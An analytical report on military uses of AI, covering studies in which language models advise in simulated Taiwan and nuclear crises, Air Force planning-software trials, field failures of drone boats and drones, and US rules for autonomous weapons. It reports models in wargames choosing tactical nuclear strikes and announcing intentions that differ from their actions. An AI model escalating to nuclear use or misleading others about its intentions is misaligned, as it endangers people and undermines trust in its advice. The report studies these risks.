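In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a version of the same Taiwan crisis but let them write their advice freely. They collected 20 answers to an identical briefing and used another language model to measure how much each pair differed in meaning. A score of 0 means that two texts are identical. In test texts, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated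 scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of different meaning.

At a temperature of 1, all five models gave answers that differed in meaning. In one pair with a score of 0.73, one of GPT-4's answers advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The other proposed spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences and letting crews use non-lethal force. The plans don't strictly contradict each other, but each would give a president a different policy to consider. The answers varied less when the models had to respond to a specific incident, probably because fewer responses were reasonable.

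Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness, but officers will still word their questions differently. When Shrivastava and colleagues reworded the briefing in 20 ways without changing its meaning, the answers at temperature 0 varied about as much as answers to a single wording at 0.2. Rewording therefore mattered, but less than the randomness at the usual setting of 1. The results show that only larger changes, such as a different crisis or role, can matter more than randomness, although the paper's abstract suggests that equivalent wording can too.

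*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, put each of 9,514 multiple-choice questions to eight newer models five times. On questions about escalation, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of these questions, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of them, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

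One trial can therefore be misleading. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a question, there is about a one-in-three chance that five trials will include no such answer (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

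Jensen and colleagues also tested adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences increased the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT and GLM, but did not significantly change the other models' answers. Changing which country the model advised had a larger effect. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and 10% of the advice to the United States.

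Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But the scenarios were otherwise identical, so the models' answers relied on assumptions about each country that weren't in the question. A staff officer might share those assumptions or not notice them.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides acted at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

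In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

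Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If its six wins had been spread at random over these 12 games, the chance of them all falling in the deadline games would be about 3%. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause.

These games also provide evidence that models rely on unchecked premises. In one, GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took. Near the deadline, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini's prediction assumed that GPT-5.2 would keep holding back even when it was about to lose for good. In another game, Claude was close to victory one turn before the deadline and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of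 weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

Payne counts another game as a dramatic failure of prediction. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack, but predicted only a nuclear threat, and all-out war followed. However, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into war, so Gemini's forecast of its opponent's choice was fairly good.

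A more direct test would put a false statement in the briefing and count how often the model questioned it. In Payne's games, the models mostly had to judge an opponent's intentions, which people also find hard.

### What a simulated choice can show

GPT-5.2 was tested in both 2026 studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference is that a player has many chances to use nuclear weapons during a game. A player with a 2% chance of doing so on each of 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games, would use them at least once in about 28% of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the design of Payne's games, in which two models responded to each other's escalation and could lose outright.

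Neither figure estimates how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons on a model's advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of such decisions. A model advising a real government would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, which could change its answers. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing that complete system, because results for a model on its own may not carry over.

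Simulations can show what a model is able to do and what changes its choices. If a model produces different plans from two equivalent briefings in a test, a military staff has good reason to check its own system for the same problem. The reasons a model gives for a decision are weaker evidence, since they may not have caused it. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 cautious, but he acknowledges that an outsider can't prove this.

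### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH, which tested planning software alongside staff. Public accounts describe the software as AI tools, algorithms and microservices, so the results may not apply to language models. In the first experiment, a staff with these tools made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Air Force figures reported by Breaking Defense.

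In DASH-2, people and software had to produce courses of action, which are detailed plans for striking given targets with given aircraft and weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives the official results, and Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* adds how long people took. For DASH-3, which involved several military services, the U.S. Air Force published figures for both people and software.

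| Measure | Human staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, time | About 16 minutes for three plans | Less than 10 seconds |
| DASH-2, workable plans | About the same as the software | 70% for one tool |
| DASH-3, time | About 19 minutes | Less than 1 minute |
| DASH-3, workable plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The claims about speed use different measures. Sixteen minutes is about 100 times as long as ten seconds, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software in DASH-2 was about 400 times faster. That figure makes sense if it compares the time per plan, since people needed more than five minutes for each plan and two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. For DASH-3, the Air Force claims the software was up to 90% faster. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves almost two minutes, which contradicts "under one minute" unless the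 90% includes another step, such as human review.

Officials also gave different accounts of how good the DASH-2 plans were. The Air Force rated the software's accuracy on par with people's. But Major General Robert Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He expected people to keep checking them for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* likewise reported that the algorithms could propose nonsensical options.

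Both descriptions can be true if people also produce many unworkable plans, as they did in DASH-3. The Air Force compared the software with human staff, while General Claude warned commanders not to use the software's plans without checking them.

The gap between 97% and 48% in DASH-3 probably exaggerates the software's general advantage, because it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The scenario was also one that Air Force training doesn't usually cover, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports. Encouragingly, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, told the Air Force that his team saw no hallucinations (invented or nonsensical output) in DASH-3. But the task had changed since DASH-2, so the higher percentage doesn't measure how much the software improved.

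### More options or more convincing mistakes

Supporters of planning software argue that it lets a commander compare many options in the time a staff needs to compare a few. Ohlund said the output of DASH-2 would allow several attacks to go ahead at the same time. Language models could also make wargames much cheaper, and Lamparth and colleagues think this could help states find ways to avoid accidental escalation.

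Critics worry more about a plausible plan with a hidden mistake than about an absurd one. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders may come to rely on a model's advice and follow it with little thought, even if a person formally makes the decision. Jensen and colleagues add that AI advisers that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal.

Fast software is useful even if it makes many mistakes, as long as the checks catch them. The time needed to check plans can cancel out much of the gain in speed. Over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems is about 300 per problem, which would take an officer five hours to check at one minute each. But a staff can stop at the first workable plan. If 70% of the plans work and an officer checks them in random order, she will find a workable one after 1.4 checks on average.

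Checks work well for quantities that another program can calculate, such as fuel and distance. They are less reliable for premises in the briefing. Suppose a briefing lists an enemy radar as destroyed, but there is a 20% chance that it still works. If every plan requires the radar to be destroyed, there is at least a 20% chance that all of them will fail, whether the software produces three plans or 300. Asking again or rewording the question won't reduce this risk while the briefing stays the same.

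A staff can reduce this risk by asking for plans that work whether or not the radar has survived. This is much easier with software that produces a plan in seconds than with people who need five minutes for each one. But somebody has to recognise that the radar report is uncertain, and a hurried officer has little reason to question the report when a well-written plan treats it as fact.

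## Autonomous systems in exercises and war

Weapons can overheat, run down a battery or lose a radio link behind a hill, which doesn't happen to game agents and planning software in a laboratory. Armed forces therefore try new systems in large field exercises, and the war in Ukraine tests them against a real enemy. Field evidence can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, but it rarely shows how well a learned agent makes decisions, because so much else can fail first. In the best-documented failures of 2025 and 2026, the reported causes are mostly heat, lost links, mechanical faults and badly configured software.

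### Drone boats that stopped

In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch and recover more than 30 uncrewed boats from a ship off California, and more than a dozen of them failed. The failed boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe, according to a Wall Street Journal report published six months later and quoted at length in the blog post *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025). The drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. A condensed quotation in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* makes it look as if all 30 boats stopped.

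The boats ran on Lattice, autonomy software from the American defence company Anduril. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused the company's representatives of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's settings. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

A wrong setting can stop a fully scripted boat as easily as one with learned software, so this failure is poor evidence of brittle learning and better evidence about fallbacks. Stopping is sensible when one boat receives a command it can't accept, but a dozen stopped boats among other ships create a new danger. The boats probably stopped for a shared reason, because if each of 30 boats had an independent 5% chance of stopping, one or two would stop on average, and the chance of a dozen stopping would be about one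 in a hundred million.

Two more accidents followed that summer. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes a July test in which a boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water but declined medical attention.

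One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. According to two other people, the Pentagon then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris defended the safety of its product. The Pentagon didn't explain the pause, so the pause doesn't prove that this software caused either accident.

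OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless calls the malfunctions AI-related. It counts the boats as AI systems because they navigate and make decisions by themselves. This definition may suit a database, but anyone who used such entries to count failures of learning would include a case in which two programs failed to exchange messages properly.

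The collision could still have involved a learned component. The second boat approached at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), and failed to avoid an object that wasn't moving under its own power. The boat might have relied on a learned recogniser to detect that object, but it might also have been following a fixed route or a person's command.

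Uncrewed boats have also had successes. In the 2026 war in Iran, the United States used a Saronic boat to help rescue a stranded helicopter crew, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*.

### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

In July 2026, the US Army held an exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin, California. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026) reports that nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allies took part and that the organisers evaluated more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit. An American regiment played the enemy and could choose its own tactics. In October, the Wall Street Journal reported that much of the new equipment had not worked as planned.

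Heat caused many of the problems. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's small attack drone Bolt-M, told DefenseScoop (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026) that it would overheat if it stayed in the air too long. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was changing the hardware, software and operating procedures. Servers also overheated and some batteries wouldn't recharge, according to the Azerbaijani news site Minval's summary of the Journal's report. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in ice water over hot equipment. Summaries of the Journal's report put the temperature at about 43 °C, while Hürriyet Daily News cites a peak of 50.5 °C. One drone with water cooling, the Perimeter 8, worked day and night, so the heat was a problem that better design could solve.

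Other drones lost contact with their operators behind ridges higher than those the soldiers knew from the plains of Colorado. Wind and competing radio signals shortened the drones' range further. To reconnect, scouts sometimes had to carry an antenna up a hill, which could have exposed their position. The simulated enemy also jammed the drones' video until operators flew them higher, but a Shadow drone kept its link despite the jamming.

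At Fort Irwin, a hill was enough to block messages. No learned agent caused these lost links, but they matter for learned agents because most studies of learned teams of aircraft assume that messages arrive.

The drones' learned software, by contrast, was little used. Some drones could follow a target automatically or fly back by themselves after losing contact, but soldiers identified the targets by looking at the video. Minval's summary adds that the drones weren't fully autonomous and that AI didn't help their operators. This is disappointing for an exercise that the Army advertised as a look at an AI-equipped force. Soldiers seldom used the software to make decisions, so the exercise is hardly evidence that its decisions are bad.

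Short flights are also ambiguous evidence of a drone's quality. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that they flew well below the advertised range partly because they shared the airspace with other aircraft and could launch only during brief periods. Minval instead reports that they used at most half of the possible flight time to save the batteries and avoid losing drones. The soldiers' explanation has nothing to do with the drones' quality, while Minval's suggests that soldiers didn't trust them to come back.

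The drones did help in some of the fighting. On the first day, Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair's platoon was down to one armoured vehicle and a handful of soldiers, but it used a drone from a hidden position to knock out passing enemy vehicles. Another unit used software that let one person fly three drones at once. Scouts also had to walk ahead of their vehicles less often. Much of the benefit came from giving people a better view and a longer-range weapon, which doesn't require a drone that makes its own decisions.

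### Faster decisions

The gains in speed at Fort Irwin came mainly from the troops' data network. Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, combines data that the Army used to keep in separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division used it, said a shared picture of friendly and enemy positions had worked well and let his troops fire and move faster, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). Military officials credited data sharing with cutting the time to plan missions and inform the troops by two thirds, Sky News Arabia reports. Ellis called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" in the Army's announcement, DVIDS's *Army leaders*.

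It is less clear where AI itself saved time. The Journal's report credits AI tools with speeding up intelligence analysis and target selection, but summaries of the report disagree about where this happened. Minval places the gains in the desert tests, while Sky News Arabia mentions them alongside real operations such as the war in Iran. The Army also tried a planner called COA-GPT at Fort Irwin. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says the aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but this is the designers' goal, not a result from the exercise.

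Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (2026) that during another exercise, African Lion in Morocco, his staff made one decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. The staff used Project Maven's targeting system. According to military and industry sources, operators could query it in plain English through Anthropic's language model Claude. A person approved the target before the artillery fired.

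Three minutes instead of two or three hours would be 40 to 60 times faster. But Leonguerrero was comparing one decision with his estimate of how long it used to take, and better radios or more practice could explain some of the difference. The figure also doesn't measure how often such decisions are right. If a staff that chooses ten targets a day gets one wrong, it would get six wrong choosing 60 at the same error rate. The error rate might also rise, because officers would give each target less attention.

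### The last stretch of an attack in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use enormous numbers of drones. In a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre said that most were remotely piloted and that jamming caused very high losses. A remotely piloted drone becomes useless once a jammer cuts its link to the pilot. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this by steering the drone automatically in the last stretch of flight, after a person has chosen the target.

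Scharre watched a Ukrainian developer demonstrate a drone. The pilot locked it onto a target and took his hands off the controls, and the drone flew into the target by itself. According to Scharre, the drone used no sophisticated machine learning. It locked onto some pixels in the camera image and kept them in the centre as it flew.

One simple way to do this is to store a small patch of the image around the chosen point. In every new image, the tracker compares the patch with nearby positions and picks the shift (*u*, *v*) that makes this sum smallest:

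*E(u, v) = Σ [I(x + u, y + v) − T(x, y)]²*

Here *T* is the brightness of each pixel in the stored patch, *I* is the brightness in the new image, and the sum covers all the pixels in the patch. The drone then turns so that the best match moves back to the centre of the image.

Onboard tracking can be very useful against jamming. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link 400 metres from a truck. It has to steer itself for at least 20 seconds, in which a truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 200 metres. A drone that flew straight to the truck's last known position would miss, while one with a tracker could follow the truck.

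The method needs no training and contains no information about what a truck looks like. The unfamiliar landscapes that confused Maven's recognisers therefore needn't trouble it, as long as the target stands out from its background. But it has weaknesses of its own, which follow from how it works:

| Change after the lock | Likely effect on a simple tracker |
|---|---|
| The target looks larger as the drone approaches | The tracker has to keep replacing its patch, and may gradually include more background until it follows a bush |
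| Smoke or fog hides the target | The best match may be something else nearby |
| Snow, rain or dusk reduces contrast | Several positions match almost equally well |
| The target turns or drives into shade | The stored patch no longer resembles it |
| The people in a vehicle surrender | None, so the attack continues |

A decoy works differently, because it mainly fools the person who chooses it. The tracker may then follow the decoy perfectly.

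A learned recogniser could fix some of these problems. It could find a tank again when the smoke clears, or detect that the patch now contains a bush. But it could fail in unfamiliar conditions, as Maven's recognisers did in snow, and if it chose its own targets, it could attack a decoy that no person had mistaken for a real target. Simple tracking avoids these errors largely because it doesn't try to recognise objects and leaves the choice of target to the pilot.

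Scharre thought in 2024 that Ukraine might be months away from weapons that could carry out entire attacks on their own. One Ukrainian company claimed to have already used such a weapon in combat, but he noted that nobody had independently verified this. Some guidance systems may well have become more advanced since his visit, so his demonstration is better evidence of what a cheap system can do than of what most drones now use.

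People outside the armed forces cannot easily check how much terminal guidance improves a drone's chance of hitting. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that the Armed Forces of Ukraine, when asked about Anduril's weapons, answered that the effectiveness of weapons is restricted information. An accurate hit rate can still mislead if it leaves out the drones that never got close enough to lock on. Suppose 50 of 100 guided drones get close enough to lock on and 35 hit. The hit rate is 70% of locks but 35% of launches. If drones without terminal guidance hit on 20% of launches, guidance has raised the rate from 20% to 35%, although an advertisement could truthfully cite 70%. Pilots may also save guided drones for clear weather or easy targets, which would make the guidance look better than it is.

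Anduril's own record in Ukraine shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. The company sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones early in the war, but they performed poorly under Russian jamming. A source told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could ruin a flight plan. This mistake resembles that of an agent that holds to an assumption from training, except that people made the assumption. Anduril replied that everyone was having trouble with jamming at the time, and that a newer model delivered in December 2023 had proved that the company had acted on the earlier lessons.

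Reports on Anduril's Altius, a drone that can carry explosives, conflict as well. The Wall Street Journal reported that soldiers in Ukraine's security service stopped using it in 2024 because it crashed and missed its targets. Britain's Defence Ministry, which had announced a contract for more of them, told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with those it received in 2025. Both could be right, since the earlier complaints came from front-line soldiers, while the navy received what the ministry called advanced drones, intended for use over the Black Sea. The ministry also has an interest in defending its purchase.

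### Finding the cause of a failure

The table compares the publicly reported causes of these and a few other failures. "Unknown" means the reported cause neither identifies a learned component nor rules one out.

| Failure | Reported cause | Learned component? | Who gives the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats idled, May 2025 | Rejected inputs; sailors wanted the configuration corrected | Unknown | Navy report, via the Wall Street Journal |
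| Towed boat accelerated, 2025 | Software failures and human error | Unknown | One unnamed source, in Dawn |
| Boats collided, July 2025 | Software failures and human error | Unknown | The same source |
| Early Ghost drones failed in Ukraine | Jamming and terrain | Unknown | Unnamed sources, in Reuters |
| Ghost X crashed in Germany, January 2025 | Rotor fault | No | Anduril, in Reuters |
| Two Altius drones crashed in Florida, November 2025 | None given | Unknown | No one |
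| Bolt-M overheated, July 2026 | Desert heat | No | A soldier and Anduril, in DefenseScoop |
| Drones lost contact, July 2026 | Ridges, wind and competing signals | No | Soldiers, in DefenseScoop |

None of these reported causes is a bad decision by a learned agent. To show that brittle learning caused a failure, investigators would have to establish that a learned component made the decision, that the situation differed from its training, and that it decides correctly in familiar situations. Engineers can test much of this by replaying the recorded sensor data on working hardware. If the software makes the same mistake at a normal temperature with a full battery, the desert heat didn't cause it.

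At Fort Irwin, the Army Test and Evaluation Command did something similar. When a soldier reported a faulty application, the command's evaluators looked for the reason in the system's digital logs. But they focused on NGC2, and the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said either that their drones weren't connected to it or that they didn't know whether they were. Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected. The command told DefenseScoop in August that it was still working on the results and had nothing to share.

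The Army had also kept the drones' makers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to fight without their help. This made the exercise more realistic but harder to learn from when something broke. One soldier reported that the Rogue 1 drone took up to ten minutes to assemble and had a 30-second delay. Its maker, Teledyne FLIR, called the delay "suspect" and said soldiers had received very little training. Without a log or a witness from the company, it is hard to tell whether the soldier made a mistake, the drone malfunctioned or the training was too short.

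A simple count of working drones is even less informative. At an earlier Fort Irwin exercise, in September 2025, a commander in the 82nd Airborne Division wanted 42 drones in the air at once and got four, according to DroneXL (2026). Too few trained pilots, flat batteries, crowded radio channels or bad software could each have produced that count.

Other faults in a system can also hide errors in its learned software. Suppose heat or a lost link ends 60 of 100 drone flights before the drone's recogniser has to identify anything. The exercise then tests the recogniser only 40 times, and a recogniser that gets 7% of targets wrong would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). Better batteries could therefore make the recogniser look worse, because more drones would fly long enough for it to make mistakes.

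### Why the public evidence is weak

Manufacturers rarely publish complete test results. Anduril told Reuters that the reported crashes were isolated examples among hundreds of tests and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but it didn't give the results of those flights, and Reuters couldn't determine how many had failed. Like the anecdotes about Maven, a list of reported crashes leaves out the ordinary cases, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

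Anduril argues that failures are a necessary part of development. "We do fail … a lot", the company wrote in a blog post quoted by The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. This is a good argument for difficult tests, since a prototype that never fails has probably had easy ones. It is less persuasive for Altius, which Anduril had described as ready for battle, and it doesn't address the sailors' complaint that the company's representatives had misguided the Navy. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, suggested to Semafor that people wanted to knock down a company that disrupts their industry. Even if he is right about their motives, the account of the Florida crashes came from an Air Force test summary.

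Official claims of success deserve the same caution. Borgeson (2026) reports in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that more than 100 assessors collected measurements and opinions at Project Convergence. Simulated units added traffic to test the network under load. But the Army was still developing better simulations of networks degraded by jamming or damage, and the officer in charge hoped to have more of this ready for the next experiment. Good performance under heavy traffic is therefore weaker evidence of how the network would perform under a determined electronic attack.

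The biggest weakness is the lack of a control group, meaning similar troops who do the same job without the new system. If a division with NGC2 plans faster than it did a year earlier, some of the gain may come from a year of practice. An exercise could measure the effect of terminal guidance much better by switching it on for a random half of the attacks, with the same pilots, drones and types of target. This would still take many flights, because even with 50 attacks in each half, a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 60% would only just stand out from chance. In a war, few commanders would agree to deny half of their pilots a system that might save the troops those pilots are protecting.

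## Deciding whether a brittle agent may be fielded

Armed forces have to decide whether to use a learned agent even though exercises and war reports rarely show how often it decides badly. In the United States, the main rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It allows autonomous weapons that pass realistic tests, though many also need approval from senior officials.

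### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

Weapons of both kinds need realistic tests. These must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't complete an attack within those limits must break it off or seek the operator's input.

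Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could do this by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, because the requirement doesn't oblige a person to approve every shot.

Outside a few exempt categories, autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. Each time, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve. The drafters evidently expected tests to miss some faults, because before fielding the reviewers check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

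The rules would probably apply to the kinds of system in earlier sections as follows:

| System | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| An armed agent like Falco that chooses its own targets | Tests and two senior reviews |
| A recogniser in a weapon that suggests targets to a person | Tests only |
| A drone that follows a target its pilot has locked onto | Tests only |
| A supervised system that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | Tests only |
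| An unarmed drone boat, or planning software on its own | Outside the directive |

The person who accepts a recogniser's suggestion counts as having selected the target, so a mistaken suggestion can lead to a strike without any senior review of the recogniser.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the senior review is. Congressional researchers reported in 2019 that they knew of no weapon that had gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, but the general duty to test still applies.

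The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum standards of reliability. Under it, developers should reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. The firefighting test showed that it is hard to know beforehand which changes are substantial for a brittle agent.

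NATO's 2021 AI strategy also leaves open how much testing is enough. Its reliability principle closely resembles the American one and calls for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. But NATO doesn't approve its members' weapons, so each state decides for itself.

### How far the rules changed in 2026

In January 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force, but this did not cancel the directive. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still described the 2023 version as current in June, when President Trump ordered an update to account for AI's growing abilities. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the same order calls for reliable, robust and controllable systems. No replacement appears to have become public by October.

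In April, the Pentagon quietly revised its doctrine for choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it, and suggests that fast wars and rivals' progress may require complete autonomy. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which is consistent with the chapter because the chapter is about future systems.

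Approval is also becoming faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September memo on defences against drones asks commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give interim approval. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The definition of "the same use" matters for a brittle agent, because a recogniser cleared in a desert may need a new test in snow even if its users, weapon and target are unchanged.

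The memo covers only defences against drones, but Project Agincourt, announced two days later, is broader. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes plans to buy autonomous systems in a new way that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and that three officials didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use.

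Ten projects can't represent 300, some were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a nonbinding memo. The uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying, because monitoring is how a military would discover that conditions had gone beyond those it tested.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a weapon fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

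*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The tests also have to be independent. If all 27 of Lockheed's intercepts succeeded and were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10.5%. But they took place in eight flights, and intercepts on the same flight share an aircraft and much of the weather. Counting each flight as a single test raises the bound to 31%.

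The bound applies only to the mix of conditions tested. Suppose testers run all 300 trials without jamming, but the enemy jams 10% of real attacks. If *f* is the failure rate without jamming and *r* the rate with it, the overall rate is:

*F = 0.9f + 0.1r*

The tests show that *f* is probably below 1% but provide no information about *r*. If the weapon always fails under jamming, *F* could be almost 11%. If the testers jam 30 of their 300 trials and see no failures, they can conclude that *r* is probably below about 10%. To show that *r* is below 1%, they would need about 300 trials with jamming.

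The number of trials needed grows quickly as conditions multiply. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three levels of jamming make 60 combinations, which would need 18,000 failure-free trials at 300 each. A simulator could run that many, but the bound would then apply only to the simulated weapon.

Retraining a network to repair it can change its behaviour in places nobody meant to alter, so strictly the 300 clean trials apply only to the old version. The directive requires new tests after a change to make sure that critical safety features still work, but a supplier that retrains a recogniser overnight, as some of Maven's did, has no time for 300 new trials in the field.

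The bound also doesn't cover an enemy who looks for the weapon's weak points, as KataGo's attackers did. This problem is older than machine learning. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, recalls that the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel on software for President Reagan's planned missile defence. Parnas argued that nobody could test the system realistically before it was needed. Its designers had to guess what enemy missiles and decoys would look like, and the enemy could change them on the day of an attack. He added that military software usually became reliable through repairs in the field, and that a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them.

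Hidden faults are most dangerous in weapons that must work the first time. His argument is weaker for a reconnaissance drone in a long war, because its users can survive some early failures and have time to fix the drone.

### A person as the safeguard

If tests can't find every fault, a human supervisor might catch the remaining ones. But supervision can also fail, as it did in 1988 when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the ship's Aegis combat system had reassigned the airliner's tracking number to a distant fighter jet. When someone asked about the old number, an operator correctly answered that it was a descending fighter, and the crew fired at the airliner.

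In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while people were "in the loop". Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026) attributes this partly to automation that left operators with a poor understanding of what the system was doing. Patriot was not a learned agent, so the shootdowns are evidence about supervision, not about brittle learning. A learned agent may be harder to supervise, because nobody can read its assumptions in its code.

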